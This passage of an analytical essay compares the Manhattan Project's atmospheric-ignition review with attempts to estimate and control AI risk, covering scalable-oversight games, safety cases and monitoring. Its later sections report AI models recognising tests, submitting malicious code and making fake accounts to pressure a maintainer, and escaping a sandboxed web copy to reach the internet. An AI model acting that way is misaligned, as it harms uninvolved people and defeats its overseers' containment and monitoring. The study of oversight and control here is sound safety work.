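This needs some qualification because Conant, one of the project's most senior civilians, clearly knew of the idea. His notes on the test, posted on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Nuclear Secrecy, record that he, Bush and Groves reached the base camp at about eight the evening before. After dinner, Oppenheimer and three other scientists gave a brief, very informal explanation, but nobody knows whether they mentioned atmospheric ignition.

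Serber's recollection is a bigger problem for Ellsberg. If a document about ignition did go to Washington and people there kept asking about it, some officials knew enough to be curious. But nobody seems to have asked them for a decision. Serber complained that Compton "didn't have enough sense to shut up about it", and saw Washington's interest as a nuisance because the physicists had already settled the matter. His attitude is better evidence for Ellsberg's complaint than any gap in the files.

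Whether Truman should have been told depends on what the physicists believed. If they were sure that ignition was impossible, they had no risk to report to him. Ellsberg argues that they were not sure, citing Fermi's supposed estimate of a ten per cent chance of ignition, but Teller's letter of October 1945 is better evidence of doubt. Truman might have wanted to hear even about a doubt that the experts considered negligible, because he had to decide what the bomb was for and whether it was still needed.

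Ellsberg's argument about timing is stronger. In 1942, Compton was weighing the risk of ignition against the risk of a German bomb. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity, and Japan was losing. Ellsberg argues that by then even a one-in-a-million chance of ignition was unjustifiable. One can disagree with him about Japan, where the fighting was still killing large numbers of people, and still find it troubling that nobody seems to have reconsidered the risk once the original reason for accepting it had gone.

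He also told The Real News Network in 2018 that the Americans could have developed the bomb without testing it. Cancelling Trinity alone would not have avoided the risk, because the first nuclear explosion would then have happened three weeks later over a Japanese city, in air containing the same nitrogen. Los Alamos trusted the simpler design of its uranium bomb enough to send it to the Pacific untested, as Richard Rhodes explains in his introduction to Serber's book, and that bomb exploded over Hiroshima. To avoid the risk, the government would also have had to give up using the bomb, which Ellsberg thought it should have done anyway.

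### Hitler and the "glowing star"

Ellsberg contrasts the American scientists with Hitler, who he says was less willing to take the chance. The Real News Network introduces its interview with him by claiming that Hitler ended the German programme in 1942 when he heard that it could end life on Earth. Ellsberg is slightly more careful, calling this fear a factor in Hitler's mind.

The only basis for this claim is the passage about the glowing star in Albert Speer's memoir, which supports a much weaker claim. Ord (2022) quotes the passage at length in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Speer wrote that his reports on the physicists confirmed Hitler's existing view that there was "not much profit in the matter", and that Hitler did not expect scientists to set the globe on fire in his lifetime. Speer does not say that Hitler cancelled anything because of the danger.

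Ord points out that the Germans were worried about runaway fission, not about igniting the atmosphere. Heisenberg may have been giving a cautious answer about controlling a reactor, which Speer took as a warning of danger to the planet.

Speer is a poor witness in any case. He published the memoir 25 years after the war, twenty of which he spent in prison, and he was keen to present himself as the reasonable man in Hitler's circle. If he was telling the truth, Hitler heard about a danger that nobody had yet calculated. American physicists did the calculation, but their president probably never heard about the danger. Hitler's reaction is not evidence that he would have stopped a bomb that was nearly ready.

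### Why the physicists checked at all

Nobody had ordered the Berkeley group to check whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and its members believed they were racing Germany. It helped that in the summer of 1942 there was no bomb for the check to delay. Even the following April, according to John Lestone in the Los Alamos article, the world had perhaps a microgram of plutonium, and the Trinity bomb needed several kilograms. By contrast, the doctors at Trinity were rewriting their fallout plans in the last weeks before a test date that Groves would not move.

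An early check also leaves time to act on a worrying answer. Alexander Zucker's group at Oak Ridge later took about eighteen months to build the equipment for measuring the nitrogen reaction. If Bethe's calculation in July 1942 had been inconclusive, physicists might have had a measurement some time in 1944, even allowing for wartime shortages. If the doubt had first come up in July 1945, they would have had to wait until 1947.

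But an early warning is not enough. Physicists had thought of fallout even before they thought of ignition. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, wrote the memorandum that started the British bomb programme. They warned in it that the wind would carry a radioactive cloud that could kill people several miles away. Five years later, Los Alamos was still working out what to do about fallout.

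The ignition check also took little work. Bethe needed a few hours, and Konopinski's longer calculation occupied only a handful of people. Protecting people from fallout, by contrast, took monitors, lorries and tents. The theorists at Berkeley also had time to consider ignition because they regarded the fission bomb as settled.

But predicting the fallout also took little work, as Hirschfelder and Magee had shown. So how little work a calculation takes can explain why a hurried project does it, but not whether anyone acts on the result.

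Scientists also don't always make easy checks, and Ord gives several examples from the wartime programmes. For two years the Americans assumed that a uranium bomb should use slow neutrons, which would have made it fizzle, until the British corrected them. British and German physicists both measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out for use in reactors. The Americans corrected the British, but the Germans never found out, and they depended on a single supply of heavy water that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. These mistakes would not have taken much work to correct, but nobody in the programmes that made them went back to check.

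The physicists answered Teller's question promptly, partly because it was close to what they wanted to discuss. Once they were working out whether deuterium would ignite, doing the same for nitrogen was a small extra step. The official history of the project covers atmospheric ignition alongside the Super, although Wellerstein, writing on Nuclear Secrecy, is unsure how closely the research on the two was linked.

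The connection with the Super affected the physicists' motives. Teller wanted fusion to be easy to start. In 1942, a mistake that favoured his weapon, such as leaving out the energy lost to radiation, would also have made the air seem easier to ignite, so any bias from his enthusiasm would have been towards caution. By October 1945, however, he was trying to answer objections to the Super, which gave him a reason to find the air safe.

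Fallout was also related to a possible weapon. Ord recounts that in 1943 some of the leading scientists feared Germany might scatter radioactive material from reactors over its enemies. They began to work out which isotopes would make the best poison and how to spread them, and gave up only after deciding that such an attack by Germany was unlikely. Nothing suggests that this work led them to plan early for the fallout from their own bomb. The overlap with weapons research evidently helped with ignition but not with fallout.

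If the physicists had been wrong about atmospheric ignition, they and their families would have died too. The people most at risk from fallout were ranchers who did not know a test was planned. This is the plainest difference between the two dangers, and it probably had some effect, but I would be wary of making too much of it.

Courage or scepticism could easily outweigh fear at Trinity. In Harvard's *Now I have become death the destroyer of the worlds* (2025), George Kistiakowsky recalls climbing to the top of the control bunker just before the explosion, fairly convinced that the physicists were exaggerating. Fear for one's own life also gives no extra reason to worry about everyone else's, because an observer in the bunker would die whether the bomb destroyed only the bunker or the whole planet.

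### Insiders with unwelcome news

Teller belonged to the small group planning the bomb, so his colleagues could not dismiss him as a crank. In a comment under Wellerstein's post, someone who evidently co-wrote *Probing the Improbable* argues that physicists took the worry about the air fairly seriously because it came from among themselves. By contrast, the commenter writes, they resisted outsiders' worries about particle colliders until resisting became embarrassing.

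The fallout case shows that being an insider could get someone a hearing but little more. Hardly anyone believed Hirschfelder and Magee, and Groves asked Nolan whether he was a propagandist.

Scientists who objected to using the bomb fared no better. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that after Germany's defeat, a committee under the Nobel laureate James Franck wrote a report arguing against using the bomb on Japan. Leo Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction and helped start the American project, organised a petition. According to Ellsberg, neither the report nor the petition reached Truman, and Groves and others warned Szilard that he could lose his security clearance. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme. Ellsberg says the authorities threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues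 why he was leaving.

These men were objecting to a policy, whereas Teller had asked a question about physics. But a bad answer to his question would have become an objection to policy too, because it would have meant not exploding the bomb.

Los Alamos could accept very bad news about whether a bomb would work. In the summer of 1944 Emilio Segrè measured plutonium from the new reactors and found that it would start to explode too early in the gun-type bomb the laboratory was designing for it. Oppenheimer dropped the design and turned to implosion, which seemed unlikely to work at the time. Segrè's result threatened the project's success, so everyone had a reason to take it seriously. The fallout warning was about what a successful bomb would do to other people, and it led to much smaller changes.

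### The check never had to overrule the schedule

The review met little resistance mainly because Bethe's answer allowed the work to continue. He did not know the answer beforehand, so it cannot explain why he made the calculation, but it does explain why nobody tried to suppress the result or had to defend it against Groves. The fallout predictions suggest what might have happened if his answer had threatened the work. Hempelmann's reassuring conclusion caused no trouble, but a more comforting memo replaced the alarming one from June within three weeks.

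The ignition review is therefore poor evidence that scientists or generals in a hurry will stop for safety. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* rightly argues that failing to check would have been worse than irresponsible. The physicists deserve credit for asking the question and trying to answer it honestly. But they never had to tell anyone to stop, so nobody knows whether Compton, Groves or Truman would have listened.

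A clear finding that the air would burn would probably have ended the project, because nobody could use such a weapon. It is harder to say whether an uncertain finding would have. If Konopinski had reported in June 1945 that the air would probably not ignite, but that he could not be sure without measuring the nitrogen reaction, Groves would have had to choose between a bomb in time for the Potsdam conference and a delay of a year and a half. The longest he delayed the test over concern about fallout was about ninety minutes, while he waited for the rain to pass, and he had other reasons to want better weather.

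Stopping the American project might not have been enough, either. Ord notes that a secret German programme could have set off the same disaster. If Bethe had found that the air would burn, the Americans would have needed to warn Heisenberg and his colleagues and convince them it was not a trick to slow them down. Compton did not address this risk in his remark about accepting Nazi slavery, since a victorious Germany might have gone on to test a bomb of its own.

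Ord describes a more general form of the problem, the "unilateralist's curse". When any of several groups can act alone, the group most optimistic about the risk decides for everyone. He suggests pooling the estimates or taking a vote, and gives an example from March 1939. Szilard and Teller wanted to keep papers on the chain reaction secret, and Fermi, who wanted to publish them, agreed to go along with the majority. Voting worked among three colleagues in New York, but there was no way to hold a vote with the Germans.

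### Would a second team have helped?

Ord gives the wartime physicists credit for putting top scientists on the question, and says that other teams might have dismissed it. But he thinks their working conditions made it hard to find the truth. Secrecy ruled out external review, so a calculation on which the world might depend got less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The scientists also wanted their country to have the bomb, which could have made them too easy to convince that the test was safe. Ord points to Castle Bravo, where the same laboratory got a forecast wrong despite spending much more time on it. He also doubts that one nation, let alone a few scientists, had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was good enough.

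Ord proposes two remedies that would have been compatible with secrecy. The project could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, or asked a separate group of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch and see whether they reached the same answer for the same reasons. Either would have needed only a few people. His examples of the neutrons and the graphite suggest that such checks would have worked, since in both cases an allied team found a mistake that the original team had stopped looking for.

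Secrecy inside the project could be just as harmful. Serber had heard that Gregory Breit, who ran the bomb-design work before Oppenheimer, made estimates that were wrong by orders of magnitude. Breit kept them so secret that nobody ever learned what they were based on. Yet Teller later chose Breit to recheck the ignition calculation before the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test. This recheck was close to what Ord has in mind for a second team, but it came six years after Trinity.

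Ord's red team would also have been asked to argue that even a small remaining chance of disaster was too much. Nobody is known to have given Breit or anyone else that task. In 1942 the team would have reported to Compton, who did not see the calculations he already had, and by 1945 to Groves.

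## Can anyone do an equivalent calculation for advanced AI?

Max Tegmark, who with Nick Bostrom had found a flaw in the safety case for the Brookhaven collider, applied the Trinity precedent to AI in May 2025. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he said AI companies must calculate the chance that a superintelligence, an AI better than people at every kind of thinking, would escape human control before they release one. He called this probability the Compton constant. He had himself calculated a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. He hoped that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

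The name comes from a doubtful story, since Compton probably never had a calculated probability. The Guardian repeats the common misquotation of his figure as one in three million. Tegmark's call is based on *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Joshua Engels and Tegmark wrote with two other researchers at MIT. The paper calls the story "apocryphal" and prints 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times Compton's figure.

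### How the model works

Engels and colleagues define the Compton constant as the probability that a superintelligent AI will escape human control. They study it through "scalable oversight", the idea that weaker AI systems people already trust could supervise stronger ones that people cannot check themselves. They model oversight as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a more capable system, Houdini, that tries to get past it.

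The model borrows the Elo ratings that chess players use. If G and H are the ratings of the Guard and Houdini at a particular game, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard an even chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time.

Skill at an oversight game is different from general ability. The four researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They assumed that a model's rating at any one game stays flat until the model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens again once better play is impossible. They saw all three stages in a simple counting game where the player who says "21" wins.

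Oversight can also work in steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage at the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both sides gain one point at the game for every point of general ability. A Guard supervising a system 400 points more able then has a 50 per cent chance of success. Adding an intermediate model halfway between them in ability creates two steps, each with a 76 per cent chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 58 per cent. A third step lowers the overall chance to 56 per cent. Without the Guard's advantage, every extra step lowers the chance of success, from 9 per cent with one step to 6 per cent with two.

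Engels and colleagues then had 15 language models play four oversight games against each other, fitted lines to the results and calculated the best number of steps for each game. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Guard | 13.5% |
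| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw planted in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain a fictional AI in a simulated story | Guard | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks best, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In all four games, the chance of success generally falls as the gap widens.

### What the 90 per cent means

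Tegmark's 90 per cent is close to the failure rate in two of these games, which may be where it came from. The same method gives 48 per cent for Debate, so the choice of game makes a large difference. The paper is more cautious than Tegmark was in the newspaper. Engels and colleagues write that their method could estimate the Compton constant once someone has applied it to realistic settings, and they describe their own games as relatively simple. (They also write that the overseer's chance of winning would serve as the estimate, when they must mean its chance of losing.)

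The estimates depend on extrapolation. The weakest of the 15 models had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1,103 and the strongest 1,377, a difference of 274 points. The headline figures are for a gap of 400, which is wider than any gap in the experiment, and a superintelligence might be much further ahead of its overseers than that. The physicists at Trinity also had to extrapolate, but they could use a theory to predict what would happen outside the range they had measured, whereas Engels and colleagues relied on straight lines that they assumed never flatten.

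The researchers also told the Houdini models to work against their overseers, so the failure rate is the chance that a system escapes *if it is trying to*. To get the overall chance of escape, one would have to multiply this rate by the chance that a superintelligence would try, which the games do not measure. As an estimate of the Compton constant, 90 per cent is therefore too high by an unknown amount. Other simplifications could bias the estimate downwards. For example, the formula treats each step of oversight as independent, but a fault that one model failed to notice in its successor might make the next failure more likely.

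The paper's most useful addition may be its point that risk accumulates with repetition. If people have to keep control of a new system at regular intervals, with the same chance p of losing it for good each time, the chance that they are still in control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls below half after seven rounds if p is 10 per cent, and after about 231,000 rounds if p is three in a million. A bomb that had once failed to ignite the air would fail again under the same conditions, but when an AI company trains a new model every few months, controlling one model doesn't guarantee control of the next.

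### How the evidence compares with LA-602

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller feared a single, definite event, the ignition of the atmosphere, and could name the process that would cause it, the fusion of nitrogen. People who worry about AI also name processes, but they define them by what a dangerous system would achieve, and each could happen in many ways that nobody has listed. For example, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes a system that evades oversight, copies itself and resists being switched off, and another that helps to build more powerful versions of itself before anyone understands them. Axios also notes that people who give odds of "doom" disagree about what it includes. Some mean human extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

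The physicists also had a well-tested theory that they could apply to a reaction nobody had measured. No comparable theory predicts from an AI model's design and training how it will behave in a new situation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) acknowledges this. It says that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity" of each new level of capability.

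AI researchers can copy part of the policy of exaggerating the dangers. Assuming that a system is hostile, as Engels and colleagues did, is a reasonable counterpart to assuming that every collision between nitrogen nuclei causes a reaction. It removes the need to know what the system would really do. But the same approach doesn't work for the system's abilities. LA-602 could use the worst value for each unknown because the worst was finite. A nucleus presents a target of limited size, and two nitrogen nuclei contain only so much energy. Nobody knows an equivalent limit on how good a future AI could be at deceiving its overseers. Assuming the worst about that ability leads automatically to the conclusion that control fails, so the calculation would be uninformative.

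The two cases differ most in their physical limits. The firmest part of the argument that the air would not ignite was a physical limit, the energy stored in nitrogen nuclei. Physics also limits computers, which need energy and cannot send signals faster than light, but those limits are so far beyond human abilities that they offer no reassurance about a system much cleverer than people.

Independent checking is easier now than it was in 1945. LA-602 stayed secret until the 1970s, whereas Engels and colleagues published their code, so anyone can repeat their calculation. But doing so would not test the doubtful part, which is whether the four games resemble the supervision of a real superintelligence.

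For the most capable systems, outsiders depend on what companies let them see. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. So readers cannot redo the assessment, and even the people who saw everything could not settle the question the way a second physicist could check Bethe's calculations.

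OpenAI went further on access in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

### Measuring something that changes

LA-602 ended with a request for a measurement, which Zucker and Reynolds made six years later. Nitrogen did not change while they built their cyclotron, but AI models would change during a similar delay. METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the tasks AI could complete would become 32 times longer in the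 roughly eighteen months that Zucker's group needed to build its equipment, and the result of such a project would describe a system that companies had long since replaced.

The full title of the METR report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include more open-ended work, which people have to judge because no program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models did less well on this work. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

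Oversight as Engels and colleagues describe it needs an overseer with good judgement, so weak judgement in AI could be a problem even if it might make a system less likely to outwit anyone. If AI keeps improving faster at tasks with checkable answers than at judging other people's work, the Guards may fall behind the Houdinis, which is the opposite of what happened in three of the four games. This is only a guess, since METR's tasks were not oversight games, but it is a reason not to trust the fitted lines very far.

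A more basic difficulty is that a model, unlike a nitrogen nucleus, may behave differently when it detects a test.

The clearest evidence comes from an accident in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills when some of them acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test (AISI 2026). In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted.

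AISI then recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's reasoning often included the claim, with unsound justifications, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Results for models from other companies were similar but less pronounced.

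Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. One explanation is better training, which would also make the models safer outside evaluations. The other is that newer models more readily recognise when they are being evaluated, which would not make them safer elsewhere.

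Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible, but it helps only to show that a system is unsafe. To argue that a system is safe, a company has to rely on good behaviour, and a model that recognises tests can behave well in them without being safe. Zucker could not have reassured anyone by measuring a small cross section if he had reason to suspect that nitrogen reacted less readily in his laboratory than in the atmosphere.

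### Safety cases

AI companies have recently begun to write safety cases, which are closer to LA-602 than to Tegmark's percentage. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". It had introduced safety cases by the time it published *Managing frontier AI risk* that November.

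*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's September guidelines. The documents should cover how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the computers contain the model, and how staff monitor it. A colleague outside the original team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. Staff should also track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour.

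This procedure is better than anything known from Trinity. The argument has to be written before the dangerous step, whereas LA-602 came thirteen months after the test. The dissenting report serves nearly the same purpose as the red team that Ord thought the Manhattan Project should have had, although its author works for the same company. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could compare two rates and report that one was always larger. A safety case for AI has no such central comparison, so its reviewers have to decide whether several imperfect safeguards are together sufficient.

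An equivalent calculation for advanced AI would be easier if someone had defined "safe enough". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the release of a highly capable model only when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and it leaves that judgement to the company's leaders. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a newer OpenAI document covers risks that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. This definition sets a threshold for the severity of an accident but no limit on its probability. A reviewer who believed that a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing such an accident could not tell from the definition whether to approve it.

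In late November OpenAI suggested that all companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and should show that their safeguards are adequate before going beyond each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on the site ai-today.org, says the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not yet specify the first limit or what would count as passing the check.

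### Should there be a number?

Other dangerous industries have numerical safety targets. In a shorter online account, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues write that the United States requires civil aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours, and nuclear reactors to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. "Requires" is probably too strong, since they cite a progress report on an aviation agency's goal and a staff paper about a reactor safety policy. But regulators do use such figures, and there are good reasons to want them for AI. A number can show that two people who both call a risk "low" disagree by a factor of a thousand. A numerical limit can also be set in advance, as Kent wanted for colliders, so that nobody can move it after seeing the result.

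These industries, however, can check their numbers. By the usual statistical rule, 300,000 flight hours without a death would show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one in 100,000 hours, and the world's airliners fly that much in about two days. Nuclear engineers can estimate a plant's risk of a meltdown without waiting for one, by combining long records of how often pumps and valves fail. No such record exists for attempts to control a superintelligence, and Engels and colleagues say there may be only one chance to get it right.

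The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in a 2024 essay, arguing that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A trustworthy probability can come from a record of similar events, like an insurer's figures for car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, but neither exists for extinction caused by AI. That leaves the personal judgement of forecasters, and nobody can tell whether a forecaster is good at estimating small probabilities of things that have never happened, even if that forecaster has predicted elections well. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not base restrictions on such figures, and should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

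Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Axios gives figures of 99.99 per cent for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10 to 25 per cent for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 per cent for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It quotes Yann LeCun, another pioneer, as considering a catastrophe "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Engels and colleagues, however, list Hinton among those who think that losing control of AI is the default outcome. He may have had different events in mind or changed his view. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

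Compton's figure of three in a million would fail the same test, since by Bethe's account he made it up. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does not apply to LA-602, the report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, because the report relies on a well-tested theory and does not convert its margins into odds. Tegmark is therefore asking for something the wartime physicists did not do. A company that announced a Compton constant of 2 per cent would be doing what Compton did in his interview with Pearl Buck, and would still fall far short of LA-602.

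The numbers' unreliability is also a poor reason to go ahead. If nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in a million, nobody can show that it is below an acceptable limit. Yampolskiy's, Amodei's and Hinton's figures are all more than 30,000 times higher than the one Compton supposedly accepted, so the difference between 10 per cent and 99.99 per cent does not matter to anyone who shares his limit. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people should not force everyone else to make large sacrifices because of a guess, however alarming. That is fair, but it shifts the dispute from the size of the risk to who has to prove their case. In *Atomic Quest* Compton put the burden of proof on those who wanted to build the bomb. Anyone who puts it on those who want to stop AI development needs a reason other than the lack of a reliable probability.

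### One system in one setting

A narrower question might be possible to answer with more confidence. Bethe's 1946 article covered only bombs that existed or were planned. The AI equivalent would be a claim about one model, running on particular computers for a particular period.

One candidate for such a calculation is the claim that a model cannot send a copy of itself out of a data centre during a training run. The feared mechanism is definite, because the copy has to leave through some connection, and engineers understand computers and networks well. They can assume the model is as hostile and clever as they like, and if the only cables run to other machines in the same sealed room, it still has no cable that leads outside. Outsiders can inspect the equipment, and since they would be measuring the room and not the model, it would not matter whether the model recognised a test. AISI drew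 much the same lesson from its accident, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

For a truly isolated machine, this argument could come close to the wartime standard. Real training runs are harder to isolate because they spread over thousands of computers whose software has undiscovered flaws, and AI models are now good at finding such flaws. The argument then assumes there is no unknown way out. The same kind of assumption left room for error in 1945, but the wartime calculation had a margin of a factor of a million, which this argument lacks. To allow for this, OpenAI's guidelines call for constant attempts to break the containment and a plan to halt every affected training run if someone discovers a weakness that undermines the safety case.

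Another kind of narrow claim is that a model is not yet capable enough to be dangerous. It resembles the argument that a fission bomb could not heat enough air. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the claim that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Such claims can be well founded, but they become outdated as models improve. METR found that public models can now manage some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If a successful escape were a 1,000-hour task, a figure invented for illustration, models would need to manage tasks about 37 times as long, which would take about nineteen months at the present rate of doubling. At that rate, the length of tasks they can manage would grow 2,500-fold in less than three and a half years, whereas bombs took sixteen years to become 2,500 times as powerful as the one at Trinity.

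Narrow claims also have to hold across many cases. If each training run had a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous escape, 10,000 runs would have about a 1 per cent chance of at least one. A sealed room is also of limited use to a company that wants to sell the model inside it. Once customers can give the model access to their email, code and bank accounts, the argument that the model is physically isolated no longer applies, and the company has to show that the model itself will behave safely.

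## Would the conditions that protected the wartime review hold for AI?

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help prepare for slowing down AI. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, and did not call for an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

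In a comment on the letter, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that American companies could probably coordinate with each other and that an arms race with China was the larger threat. Zhao cited the Manhattan Project as a warning, saying that its scientists had thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and had tested the bomb anyway.

A long reply soon appeared online, arguing that Zhao had the history wrong. The reply agreed that the physicists had raised the danger, but denied that they had tested the bomb without knowing whether everyone would die. It said they had ruled out Teller's idea on a blackboard at Los Alamos.

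The reply is closer to the evidence than Zhao's comment. The physicists worried mainly about nitrogen and had decided before the test that it would not burn. But the reply takes its physics from LA-602, a 1946 report, and puts the risk at zero "with reasonable certainty". Although that is a fair verdict on the report, the physicists had less evidence in July 1945, as Teller admitted to Fermi that October.

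Zhao's main point was that people in a race accept risks they would otherwise refuse. The ignition review is not evidence for or against this, because its result allowed the work to continue. The fallout from the same test would have been a better example, because Groves had a deadline and the people exposed to it had no say.

Would a check like Bethe's survive inside an AI company? Bethe did his in a few hours, before there was a bomb to delay. He would have died with everyone else if he had wrongly ruled out ignition. He could also speak freely to his colleagues, and nobody minded his answer.

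### Checking early and cheaply

People in AI were worried early enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on the risks of AI in 2016, before the company existed. But people can warn of a danger early without checking it early, as the history of fallout showed. Three years before anyone had a bomb, Bethe could check whether one would ignite the air, because he had a theory that applied. An AI company mostly has to wait until it has a model to test, and by then it has spent a lot of money on the model and made plans for it.

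OpenAI's experience with a model called Astra is typical. The company was already training and testing Astra when it decided, on 7 August 2026, that the model might have reached "Critical", the level of hacking ability at which its rules require safeguards even during development. Staff then had to move the work to more secure computer systems, and a significant part of it was still on hold eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

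The July letter was partly an attempt to recover the advantage of being early. OpenAI endorsed it as a company and said that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to slow it down. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that companies and governments must prepare for a slowdown in advance, because otherwise they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods. That seems right, but even with those preparations, someone would still have to find out whether a particular model was dangerous.

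Checking also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's monitoring system uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it watches, though the figure varies a good deal between tasks.

Bethe's calculation took one evening, but a company has to pay for monitoring for as long as it runs a model, and it can save money at any time by monitoring less. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training in which models used tools. In this respect, AI safety is more like the fallout precautions at Trinity, which required lorries and monitors, than the ignition review.

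### Eleven days without training

The wartime review never caused a delay, whereas OpenAI has accepted several. After its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, it paused some of its research. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. The best-documented delay is the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

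That pause began with a training exercise in which the model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web with no connection to the real one. It found a gap in the filter, reached the internet and used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports. The procedure OpenAI had described in August required staff to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, so if it applied here, they were two hours late.

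OpenAI stopped the training run. It then halted all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other gaps.

The company already had a safety case for this work. IANS quotes OpenAI as saying the case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did detect the breach, but it helped less than it should have because detection did not end the breach. Ord and colleagues had warned about this kind of mistake, in which the reasoning is sound but the model of the situation is wrong.

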